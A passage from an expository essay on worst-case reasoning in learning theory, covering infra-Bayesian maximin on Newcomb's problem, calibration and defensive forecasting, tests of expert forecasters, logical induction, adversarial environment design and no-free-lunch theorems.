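| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
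| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the trick, the two wrong predictions no longer affect the worst case, so maximin picks one box. The agent never receives the infinite reward, which serves only to express "the prediction is always right" as a law. An agent can include this law in its class alongside others in which the contents of the box do not depend on its choice. If it plays repeatedly, it can learn which kind of world it is in by occasionally taking one box. Appel has since said that the trick, which may look artificial, follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

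The standard trick of giving the agent infinite reward when a prediction about it is wrong works only if the error would come to light. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it. Murphy, the adversary who picks the worst case, can leave the box empty by predicting that the agent would have taken both. The agent never sees a full box, so it never shows the prediction to be wrong and gets no infinite reward. The trick therefore can't reward an agent for what it would have done in a situation that never arises.

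Success on Newcomb's problem isn't an argument for pessimism either. Kosoy agrees that an agent that assumed the best case would also take one box if a wrong prediction brought an infinite punishment. It would assume the prediction must be right, because that is better for it.

Aryal and colleagues analyze a version of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts that choice with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Increasing p therefore raises the expected contents of the opaque box at a rate of 10(2α − 1) and lowers the expected gain from the transparent box at a rate of 1. Taking only the opaque box is better if 10(2α − 1) > 1, which means an accuracy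 above 55%.

The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the predictor responds to its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same information would have done equally well.

### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Savage proposed minimax regret in a 1951 review, where he objected that maximin is so pessimistic that an agent using it could ignore any amount of evidence. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a case in which this would happen. An agent receives signals of unknown quality about which of two states it is in. If it assumed the worst, it would treat the signals as worthless and ignore them. Che and colleagues therefore use minimax regret, comparing the agent's belief with that of somebody who knows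 the signals' quality.

Suppose two states are equally likely at first, and the agent receives one signal whose accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Che and colleagues show that the agent should assign a probability of 3/4 to the state the signal indicates. The correct probability is 1/2 if the signal is worthless and 1 if it is perfect. An answer of 3/4 is off by 1/4 in both cases, and any other answer would be further off in one of them.

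Even under this milder rule, worst-case regret does not shrink to zero as the number of signals n grows, because for any n, the signals could be of such low quality that n of them are still hard to interpret. If the quality is fixed and the signals are at least slightly informative, the agent eventually learns the state, but its error shrinks only as e^(−C√n) for some constant C, while the error of someone who knows the quality shrinks exponentially in n. The agent therefore needs on the order of n² signals to match the accuracy that person reaches with n.

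As a compromise, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. If the agent gives weight w to the worst case, arm A is worth 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.5w. This is more than B's 0.5 if w is below 0.8, so only a fairly pessimistic agent picks B. But the problem doesn't determine which weight to use, and the agent isn't guaranteed a payoff as high as the weighted average. At equal weights A is worth 0.65, but an agent that picks it may succeed only 40% of the time.

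One of Kosoy's two replies to the charge of pessimism is that the prior over laws limits how pessimistic the agent is, because the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. When asked why an agent should plan for the worst case when it might have a stroke in the next few seconds, she answered that a law in the prior can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent will learn that law and plan accordingly.

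Appel added that hopeless laws don't influence the agent's choices. Suppose an agent gives 95% probability to an ordinary bandit problem and 5% to a law that allows anything, including a meteor that kills it. Every action has the same worst case under the second law, so that law lowers the value of all actions equally and doesn't affect which is best. If the agent had no probabilities for the two laws, it would instead assume that the meteor was coming, and might spend its time on whatever still seemed worthwhile, such as saying goodbye to people.

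Kosoy also replies that maximin provides guarantees, while assuming the best case doesn't. If a class of laws is learnable and the true environment obeys one of them, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that law allows it to guarantee. Appel and Kosoy point out that this also lets the agent benefit from a friendly environment, because several laws can be true at once. Suppose arm A succeeds at least 80% of the time. The laws "between 0.4 and 0.9" and "between 0.8 and 0.9" are then both true. If both are in the class, low regret under the second requires the agent to average about 0.8, so it can't keep pulling B for 0.5.

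This answers Savage well, but only if the class contains the narrower law. In one of the experiments by Aryal and colleagues, the class contained a single law, under which the first arm succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and Murphy can change both probabilities in every round. Their agent always pulled the second arm, and would have done so however often the first arm did better.

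In another experiment, Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. They compared it with a Bayesian agent that assigned a probability of either 99% or 1%. The table shows the median regret.

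| Share of worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian with an accurate prior | Bayesian with an inaccurate prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | Not reported |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of the large loss. If so, a regret of 39.6 in a safe world means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. Its caution reduced regret by far more than this in risky worlds, but only compared with a Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong. Under the same assumptions, the arm that gives a reward more often is worth pulling only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%, so a Bayesian who put that probability at 5% would also have been cautious.

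An infra-Bayesian agent could avoid most of its losses in safe worlds by assigning probabilities to the safe and risky laws, as in Kosoy's first reply. But it would then depend on those probabilities just as a Bayesian does. With a 1% prior for risky worlds, it would make the same choices as the Bayesian whose median regret was 609.6.

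## Can worst-case tests verify a forecaster or an agent?

The guarantees so far apply to agents whose policy we know. A tester often has to judge a forecaster from its record alone. A good record might reflect luck or an easy environment, so the tester would like a test that only a knowledgeable forecaster could be sure of passing. Most of the obvious tests don't meet this standard, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass them in every environment.

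### Calibration

One rainy day doesn't show whether a 25% forecast of rain was wrong, but a tester can check a forecaster's calibration over many days. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid proposed taking all the days with a forecast close to some value, such as 70%, and checking how often it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if the share of rainy days matches the forecast at every value.

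Experts often fail this test badly. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote Philip Tetlock's figures for pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

The usual measure is the calibration score:

K = Σ (n(p)/T) × (r(p) − p)².

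Here n(p) is the number of days, out of T, on which the forecast was p, and r(p) is the share of those days on which it rained. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. Tetlock's optimists missed by 50 percentage points on their rosy forecasts, which gives those forecasts a score of 0.25.

A low calibration score doesn't make forecasts useful. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters when rainy and dry days alternate. One always says 50%, and the other says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day. Both are perfectly calibrated. The table adds a third forecaster, who says 90% before rainy days and 10% before dry ones.

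| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% or 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It is the sum of the calibration score and the refinement score, which measures how mixed the weather is among days with the same forecast. The third forecaster is the only one to fail the calibration test, but anyone planning a picnic would prefer those forecasts to a constant 50%.

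### Nature against the forecaster

In 1985, Dawid and Oakes each showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration score never falls below 0.25.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), also by Foster and Vohra, showed that the forecaster can avoid this failure by randomizing. Nature may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but it must choose today's weather before seeing the randomly drawn forecast. The forecaster can then bring the calibration score arbitrarily close to zero on every sequence, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

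Foster and Vohra later gave a short proof that treats the test as a zero-sum game:

- Limit the forecasts to a finite list, such as whole percentages. The forecaster wants a low calibration score, and Nature wants a high one.
- Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomization. The forecaster could calculate the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest percentage. Over enough days, these forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated.
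- By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference in such a game which side announces its randomized strategy first. So the forecaster has a single strategy that keeps the expected score just as low whatever Nature does.

This strategy uses no knowledge of the weather, and it isn't especially slow to become calibrated. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) notes that the calibration error of several published strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and proves that this rate is the best possible in general.

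### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives a way for the forecaster to pass the test without randomizing. It replaces the calibration score with a gambler, Sceptic, who starts with $1 and bets against the forecasts. If the forecast is p, a bet of size s on rain earns s(1 − p) if it rains and loses sp if it doesn't. A negative s is a bet against rain. Sceptic may never risk more money than he has.

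If the forecasts are the true probabilities, Sceptic has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying his money by 100. A hundredfold gain is therefore strong evidence against the forecasts. Conversely, Jean Ville proved that if a statistical test has less than a 1% chance of rejecting the true probabilities, Sceptic has a betting strategy that multiplies his money more than a hundredfold whenever the test rejects. So a forecaster who could prevent every betting strategy from multiplying Sceptic's money a hundredfold would pass every such test.

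Suppose that before each forecast, Sceptic has to announce the bet S(p) he would make at every possible forecast p, and that S(p) changes continuously with p. The forecaster can then respond as follows:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, forecast that p. Sceptic makes no bet.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, forecast 100%. Sceptic has bet on rain at a price that leaves him nothing to win.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, forecast 0%.

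A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so these are the only possible cases, and Sceptic's money never grows. For example, a Sceptic who thinks the chance of rain is 70% might bet on rain at any lower forecast and against it at any higher one. The forecaster says 70%, where Sceptic bets nothing, and doesn't need to know where the figure came from.

When Nature makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, the defensive forecasts settle close to 50%. It rains on the days when they are slightly below 50% and stays dry when they are at 50% or slightly above. A tester who could tell 49.999% from 50% would see that the forecaster is always on the wrong side. But Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision could detect this. Such a tester would see a forecast of about 50% every day and rain on about half of the days.

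Randomizing also hides which side of the line a forecast falls on. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) combines the two methods by calculating a defensive forecast and then randomly rounding it. With whole percentages, a forecast of 50.4% becomes 50% with probability 0.6 and 51% with probability 0.4. Nature may know the 50.4% but not the result of the rounding. The published forecasts then pass even a calibration test with sharp boundaries between values.

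A defensive forecaster's predictions depend entirely on the test. If the test requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days, Perdomo and Recht show that the forecaster can repeat yesterday's weather, saying 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day. Over a thousand days, the sum of the forecasts differs from the number of rainy days by at most one, so the forecaster passes the test even if rainy and dry days alternate and every forecast is wrong.

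In another of their examples, a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature stays below it 90% of the time. The forecaster can meet this requirement almost exactly, without looking at the weather, by saying 100°C on nine days out of ten and −100°C on the tenth.

Stricter tests lead to more sensible forecasts. Vovk and colleagues built a forecaster to pass a stricter test, which examines each forecast value separately. The forecaster started with no knowledge of the data and had to learn from it to pass. They gave it 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts moved fairly quickly towards 0 when the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but lingered around one half, "as if expecting the process to reverse".

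### Why passing doesn't prove knowledge

A tester could respond by adding more checks. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, over odd-numbered days and over even-numbered days. It fails on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Foster and Vohra call a rule for picking out such days a checking rule. They report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that for any countable collection of checking rules, some forecaster can pass them all on every sequence. The collection can include every rule a computer program could carry out.

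More general tests have the same weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and rarely rejects a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. He proves that, whatever sequence occurs, an ignorant forecaster can pass the test with the same probability that it guarantees to a truthful forecaster.

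The proof again starts by letting Nature announce a randomized strategy. Nature might toss a coin to decide between a 90% chance of rain every day and a 10% chance every day. This is still a probability distribution over sequences of weather. A forecaster who knew it would say 50% on the first day and, if it rained, 82% on the second. These are the true probabilities given what has happened so far, so the test would rarely reject them. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a strategy that works without the announcement.

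In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) consider a tester, Alice, who judges an expert, Bob, using only the weather so far and the forecasts he has actually made. If her test rejects the true probabilities at most 5% of the time, Bob can pass with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, however long she collects data before giving a verdict. He needs to know the test, but keeping it secret gives Alice little protection because, according to Foster and Vohra, he can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. Shmaya extends the result to every Borel test, a class that covers practically any test anyone would use.

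A calibrated forecaster is still useful because, in the long run, people who act on its forecasts couldn't have done better with any other fixed response to each forecast value. For example, someone might take an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 40%. If it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, they couldn't have done better by leaving the umbrella at home on all those days. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that this guarantee holds for every decision with bounded payoffs. However, it also covers someone who hears "50%" every day while rainy and dry days alternate, and who therefore carries an umbrella all year.

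### Tests that are harder to fake

The impossibility results depend on what the tester may look at, how much computation the forecaster can do, and which theories the test allows. Changing any of these conditions can make it possible for a test to expose an ignorant forecaster.

A tester can ask the forecaster for a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for situations that may never arise, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed a test that assigns each theory a set of sequences. The theory gives this set probability one, while most other theories give it probability zero. The theory fails if the actual sequence falls outside the set. An ignorant forecaster risks failing because they must commit to one theory at the start. The first version of the test had a loophole, but Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test*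 (2009) constructed one that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing.

Tests of complete theories seem to have little practical value. Few weather forecasters could write down what they would say after every possible history. Foster and Vohra also note that such a test can take extremely long to reject a bad theory, even when it is guaranteed to do so in finitely many days.

A test can also exploit the forecaster's limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that reads the bits as a large number followed by a list of its factors. It fails any forecaster who doesn't give a high probability to the correct factors when they appear. Checking the factors takes only multiplication, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A forecaster who knows the process that produces the bits may already know the factors, while one who doesn't would have to compute them. The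 strategies that pass every test exist in principle, but some may take too long to run.

A test can also restrict which theories are permitted. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein allow only processes that a forecaster could learn from data and for which new evidence eventually stops changing predictions about the distant future. The forecaster must name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies accurately. A forecaster who knows the process can do this, but Al-Najjar et al. prove that an uninformed one can't reliably pass.

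The restriction has to be loose enough that the expert is still useful. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that if Alice knew each day's weather was independent with a fixed chance of rain, she could estimate that chance from the data and wouldn't need Bob. A restriction also makes the test reject a true theory outside the permitted class.

Comparing two forecasters seems the most practical approach. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day, and one forecaster says 70% while the other says 50%. If it rains on 70 of the first 100 days, the first forecaster will have given the actual sequence of rainy and dry days about 3,700 times the probability that the second did. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein show that if one of the two is informed, a test of this kind can identify an informed forecaster within a fixed time. Feinberg and Colin Stewart instead group the days by what the other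 forecaster said and check each forecaster's calibration within each group. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% fails this test if the other correctly says 100% for the rainy days and 0% for the dry ones.

Both tests require at least one forecaster to know the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that two forecasters who don't know it can each produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test, even without coordinating. A forecaster who knows the rival's method can also treat the comparison as a known test.

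Foster and Hart's "calibeating" procedure helps to identify what an expert adds. It replaces each of the expert's forecasts with the average outcome so far on days when the expert made the same forecast. If it has rained on 60% of the days when the expert said 90%, the procedure forecasts 60%. In the long run, its Brier score is no worse than the expert's refinement score, which is the expert's Brier score without the calibration error. The procedure keeps the useful way the expert sorted the days and corrects only the numbers. Anyone can make that correction, so the expert's knowledge lies in the sorting. But a tester can't tell what refinement score is good enough without knowing how predictable the weather is. If a fair coin toss decides whether it rains each day, nobody can expect a score better than 0.25.

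### Logical induction

A forecaster can also face a large but limited class of adversaries. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the betting test to mathematical claims. Every day, a reasoner assigns each mathematical sentence a probability, while a separate program gradually proves more theorems. The probability acts as the price of a share in the sentence, which pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

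A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy or sell. Its trades can depend on the prices, but only continuously, like Sceptic's bets. We value its shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n is at most some polynomial in n.

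The criterion forces the reasoner to give sensible probabilities to claims it can't yet prove. Suppose that every day it prices a new claim of the form "this very distant digit of π is a 7", and that no efficient program can find a pattern in those digits. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share a day and gain about 5 cents a share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

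Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable reasoner can satisfy the criterion. Their algorithm goes through a list of traders, limits how much each can lose and combines their trades. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, just as a continuous S(p) that changes sign must be zero somewhere.

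The same method handles a sentence that seems designed to defeat it: "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price on day n is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and a seller gains 60 cents. A reasoner whose prices for these sentences stayed well away from 50 cents would therefore lose money day after day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 50 cents as n grows.

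At exactly 50 cents the sentence is false, so sellers still gain. But as sellers get richer, they trade more and push the price slightly below 50 cents, where the sentence is true and buyers gain. To profit every time, a trader would have to switch from buying to selling exactly at 50 cents, which a continuous rule can't do. A continuous rule that switches within a thousandth of a cent works only until prices get closer to 50 cents than that.

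The reasoner can beat these traders partly because it does far more computing than any of them, too much for anyone to run it for long. The criterion also concerns only the long run. A trader may win a million dollars from a reasoner that satisfies it, provided the winnings eventually stop growing. A tester therefore can't tell from any finite record of prices whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues could prove that theirs does because they had its algorithm.

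### Friends and foes

An agent's actions can affect what happens next, so tests of agents need an environment that responds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes a simple one. The agent repeatedly chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In one room, the environment places the reward at random. In another, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the third, a foe predicts the choice the same way and puts the reward in the other box.

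With the friend, the agent should be predictable and always choose the same box. With the foe, tossing a coin guarantees a one-half chance of the reward. An agent could do even better if this foe's predictions depend mostly on the last choice, because alternating between the boxes would then find the reward every time. But a foe that expected alternation would leave the same agent with nothing, so a high score against one adversary may show only that the agent has found that adversary's weakness.

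Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, proposed a scale from hostile to friendly. An environment starts with a default probability Q(z) for each of its possible moves z. It has some information about the agent's strategy and shifts these probabilities to

P(z) ∝ Q(z) × e^(βU(z)),

where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the environment plays z. If β is zero, the environment ignores the agent. A positive β makes it favour moves that help the agent, and a negative β makes it favour moves that hurt. The further β is from zero, the more strongly the environment reacts.

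They illustrate this with four slot machines that each have two arms. In every round, the machine puts a reward behind one arm, by default behind the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. One agent picks arms by tossing a coin for 1,000 rounds. Another pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second 500 times. The formula gives these average rewards:

| Machine | β | Coin tosses | Fixed order |
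|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Both agents pull each arm about equally often, so the difference in reward shows whether the machine reacts to predictability. An agent could use the same comparison to find out what kind of environment it is in. But the comparison detects only reactions that occur during the trial. A machine that was indifferent for 1,000 rounds and then turned hostile would look the same during those rounds as one that stayed indifferent.

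### Searching for the worst environment

Researchers can train a second program, the designer, to search for environments in which an agent does badly, instead of testing the agent against a fixed opponent. If the designer were rewarded for minimizing the agent's reward, it could build mazes with no way out, from which researchers would learn nothing about the agent. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) avoid this by rewarding the designer for the agent's regret. They estimate regret by training a second agent on the same mazes and subtracting the first agent's reward from the second's. The designer gets nothing for an impossible maze, because both agents fail, and does best with mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't.

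Searching for environments where an agent has high regret can expose failures that average performance hides. Suppose an agent should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top corner in 9,999 of every 10,000 training mazes. An agent that has learned always to go to that corner succeeds 99.99% of the time. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen mazes has about a 90% chance of including none that reveals the mistake. But the agent's regret is as large as possible in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so a designer that looks for high regret has a strong incentive to produce one.

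*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its average reward in training is nearly the best possible. Under the paper's assumptions, this can't happen if the agent's largest regret is nearly as small as possible. In the paper's grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly generated levels learned the wrong goal. Agents trained on levels selected for high regret were more robust, although the training didn't always find a minimax-regret policy.

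The proof applies to an agent that has low regret in every level, and a search for bad levels can't confirm that an agent does. If the designer finds a maze with a regret of 0.3, the largest regret is at least 0.3, but if it finds no such maze, the agent may be good or the designer may have missed one. The regret estimate can also hide a failure, since a difficult maze that neither agent can solve looks the same as an impossible one.

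A tester can check every case if the class is small enough. There are about a million sequences of 20 bits, so a computer could run a known predictor on all of them. There are 2^1000 sequences of 1,000 bits, so nobody could check them all, and random samples would almost certainly miss the single sequence on which a deterministic predictor is always wrong. A tester who has the predictor's code can build that sequence directly with the diagonal construction. The regret bound for the Hedge algorithm is proved for all 2^1000 sequences, so it doesn't require running the algorithm on any of them.

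## Are worst-case results uninformative?

Every deterministic predictor has a sequence on which it is wrong in every round, so the existence of such a sequence seems to be no evidence that a particular predictor is bad, or worse than another.

### The symmetry objection

The same symmetry can make optimality results uninformative. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment of a class and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that his theoretical agent AIXI is Pareto optimal, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy is, if the class contains all computable environments. Suppose a rival does better than policy π in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history. In another environment, that history occurs, and the agent afterwards gets the highest reward forever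 if it acts as π does and nothing if it acts as the rival does. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. Even an agent that repeats one action forever is therefore Pareto optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that this other environment needs only finitely many states, so much smaller classes have the same problem.

Counting the sequences on which a predictor fails doesn't help either. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) uses the same standard of learning as Legg, which requires every guess to be right from some point on. After a deterministic predictor's last mistake on a sequence, its guesses determine the rest of that sequence. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so the predictor learns only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

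However, predictors that all fail somewhere can still differ in quality. Let p be a predictor and z its nemesis, a sequence on which p is always wrong. A new predictor can guess the bits of z as long as the history matches z, and copy p after the first mismatch. It learns z and everything p learns, because on any sequence other than z it eventually makes the same guesses as p. The new predictor has its own nemesis, and the same construction can improve it. Belot calls this kind of result "better-but-no-best". So the objection is right that having a nemesis proves nothing against an agent, but it doesn't follow that all agents are equally good.

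### Simple nemeses and informed ones

Some failures count against a predictor more than others. The predictor "alternate" fails on the sequence 0000..., and few people would want a predictor that does. By Legg's lemma, every predictor fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, but a very complicated predictor might also fail on 0000... Knowing which simple sequences a predictor fails on is therefore more informative than knowing whether it fails on any sequence.

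Simplicity depends on the programming language, though. Switching languages changes the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor by only a constant, but the choice matters much more for agents that act. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and can bring AIXI's arbitrarily close to the minimum.

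In their proof, Leike and Hutter choose a language in which one hostile environment is very simple. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows some policy π, but never gives another reward once the agent deviates. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives this environment a probability of 99%, and its average reward can be at most 1. Deviating is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent follows π unless it expects π to earn even less. While it follows π, it never finds evidence against the hostile environment, because that environment looks normal. The language is contrived, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out a natural one.

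Nemeses also differ in the information they need. To defeat a sophisticated predictor on purpose, an environment has to run a copy of it or find out its guesses in some other way. An opponent with the predictor's source code can do this, but the weather doesn't. AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems* similarly describes the sequences on which an algorithm does badly as perhaps random or "designed to trick it".

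This is a good reply when nothing in the environment models the agent, but it has exceptions. We found the sequence 1010... by consulting the majority predictor at every step, yet a blinking light would produce the same sequence without any model of the predictor. Similarly, setting up Skalse's boxes requires calculating what a theory advises, but not knowing who is choosing. So even if designing a worst-case environment requires knowledge of the agent, the agent may encounter one that was produced without that knowledge.

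### The no-free-lunch theorem

A stronger version of the symmetry objection compares agents' average results instead of their worst ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with somebody who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. In the guessing game, this means predicting three bits. There are eight possible sequences and 128 deterministic predictors, since a predictor needs a guess for each of seven possible histories. Averaged over the eight sequences, every predictor gets exactly 1.5 bits right:

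- Take any deterministic predictor, and mark each guess as right or wrong. Every sequence produces one of eight patterns, such as "right, wrong, right".
- The predictor and the pattern together determine the sequence. If the first guess is 0 and the pattern begins with "wrong", the first bit must be 1. This tells us the predictor's next guess, and we can work out the remaining bits in the same way.
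- So no two sequences produce the same pattern, and each of the eight patterns occurs exactly once.
- The eight patterns contain 12 right guesses in total, and 12/8 = 1.5.

A randomized predictor picks among deterministic ones by chance, so it also averages 1.5.

The table shows the number of correct guesses for four predictors. The "tilted coin" predictor tosses a fair coin for its first guess. For its second, it repeats the first bit with probability 3/4. For its third, it repeats the first two bits if they agree and tosses a fair coin if they don't.

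| Sequence | Always 0 | Majority | Alternate | Tilted coin (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The theorem implies that all predictors have the same average regret, but worst-case regret can still distinguish between them. Every deterministic predictor gets all three bits wrong on one sequence. The better constant guess is wrong at most once on that sequence, so the predictor's regret there is at least 2. The tilted coin has an expected regret of 0.75 on all eight sequences. No predictor can guarantee less, because every predictor's regret averages 0.75 over those sequences.

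The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash* prefers to state the theorem with an adversary instead of an average. An adversary can hold every predictor to 1.5 correct guesses or fewer, without any assumption that all sequences are equally likely. Although the review calls this version "equivalent if not stronger", the adversarial version doesn't imply that all predictors are equally good, as the average version does.

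### Is equal weighting neutral?

David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems for machine learning in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His best-known example compares two ways a scientist can choose an algorithm after holding back part of the data. Cross-validation picks the algorithm that predicts the held-back data best, and anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods perform equally well.

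Critics reply that giving every sequence the same weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each bit. Even after 999 zeros, half of the remaining weight is on sequences that continue with another zero, so no amount of evidence helps predict the next bit. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Carnap objected in 1950 that this weighting never lets experience influence expectations.

Equal weights also depend on what we count. Suppose we give equal weight to each possible number of 1s, from none to three, and divide that weight equally among the sequences with that many 1s. The sequences 000 and 111 then get a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six get 1/12 each. The majority predictor now averages 1.83 correct guesses, "always 0" averages 1.5 and "alternate" averages 1.17. This weighting looks as impartial as the original, but it favours predictors whose guesses match the earlier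 digits.

Wolpert replied that a different weighting could favour any algorithm, but that the algorithms come out equal again if we average over all possible weightings. He concluded that anyone who uses a particular algorithm has to justify the weighting that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average again assumes equal weights, one level higher. They also ask what a probability distribution over learning problems would describe. If it describes somebody's beliefs, those beliefs need not be uniform. If it describes physical chances, we have no reason to think that learning problems come from a single distribution.

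Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems are an argument for assuming a uniform distribution over problems. He writes that the theorem for search matters primarily because it shows that an algorithm that does particularly well on one set of problems must do correspondingly badly on all the others. Its performance in practice depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is used on. Showing that this distribution isn't uniform doesn't justify choosing a particular algorithm, because the distribution might favour a different one.

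*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the world is massively structured and that Solomonoff induction can exploit this structure without specifying it in advance. Wolpert thinks such arguments assume a particular prior, and he seems to be right, because Solomonoff's predictor favours sequences that short programs can print. This assumption is much weaker than those most learners make, and far more plausible than the assumption that all sequences are equally likely.

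### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that involves no averaging: for any rule that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. They deny that this leaves every learning method unjustified. Many methods take both data and a model that the user supplies, and we can ask whether such a method makes good use of whatever model it is given.

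Their main example is empirical risk minimization. The user supplies a set of N classifiers, and the method picks the one that makes the fewest errors on n training examples. If the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its expected error rate on a new draw exceeds that of the best classifier in the set by at most

√((ln N)/(2n)).

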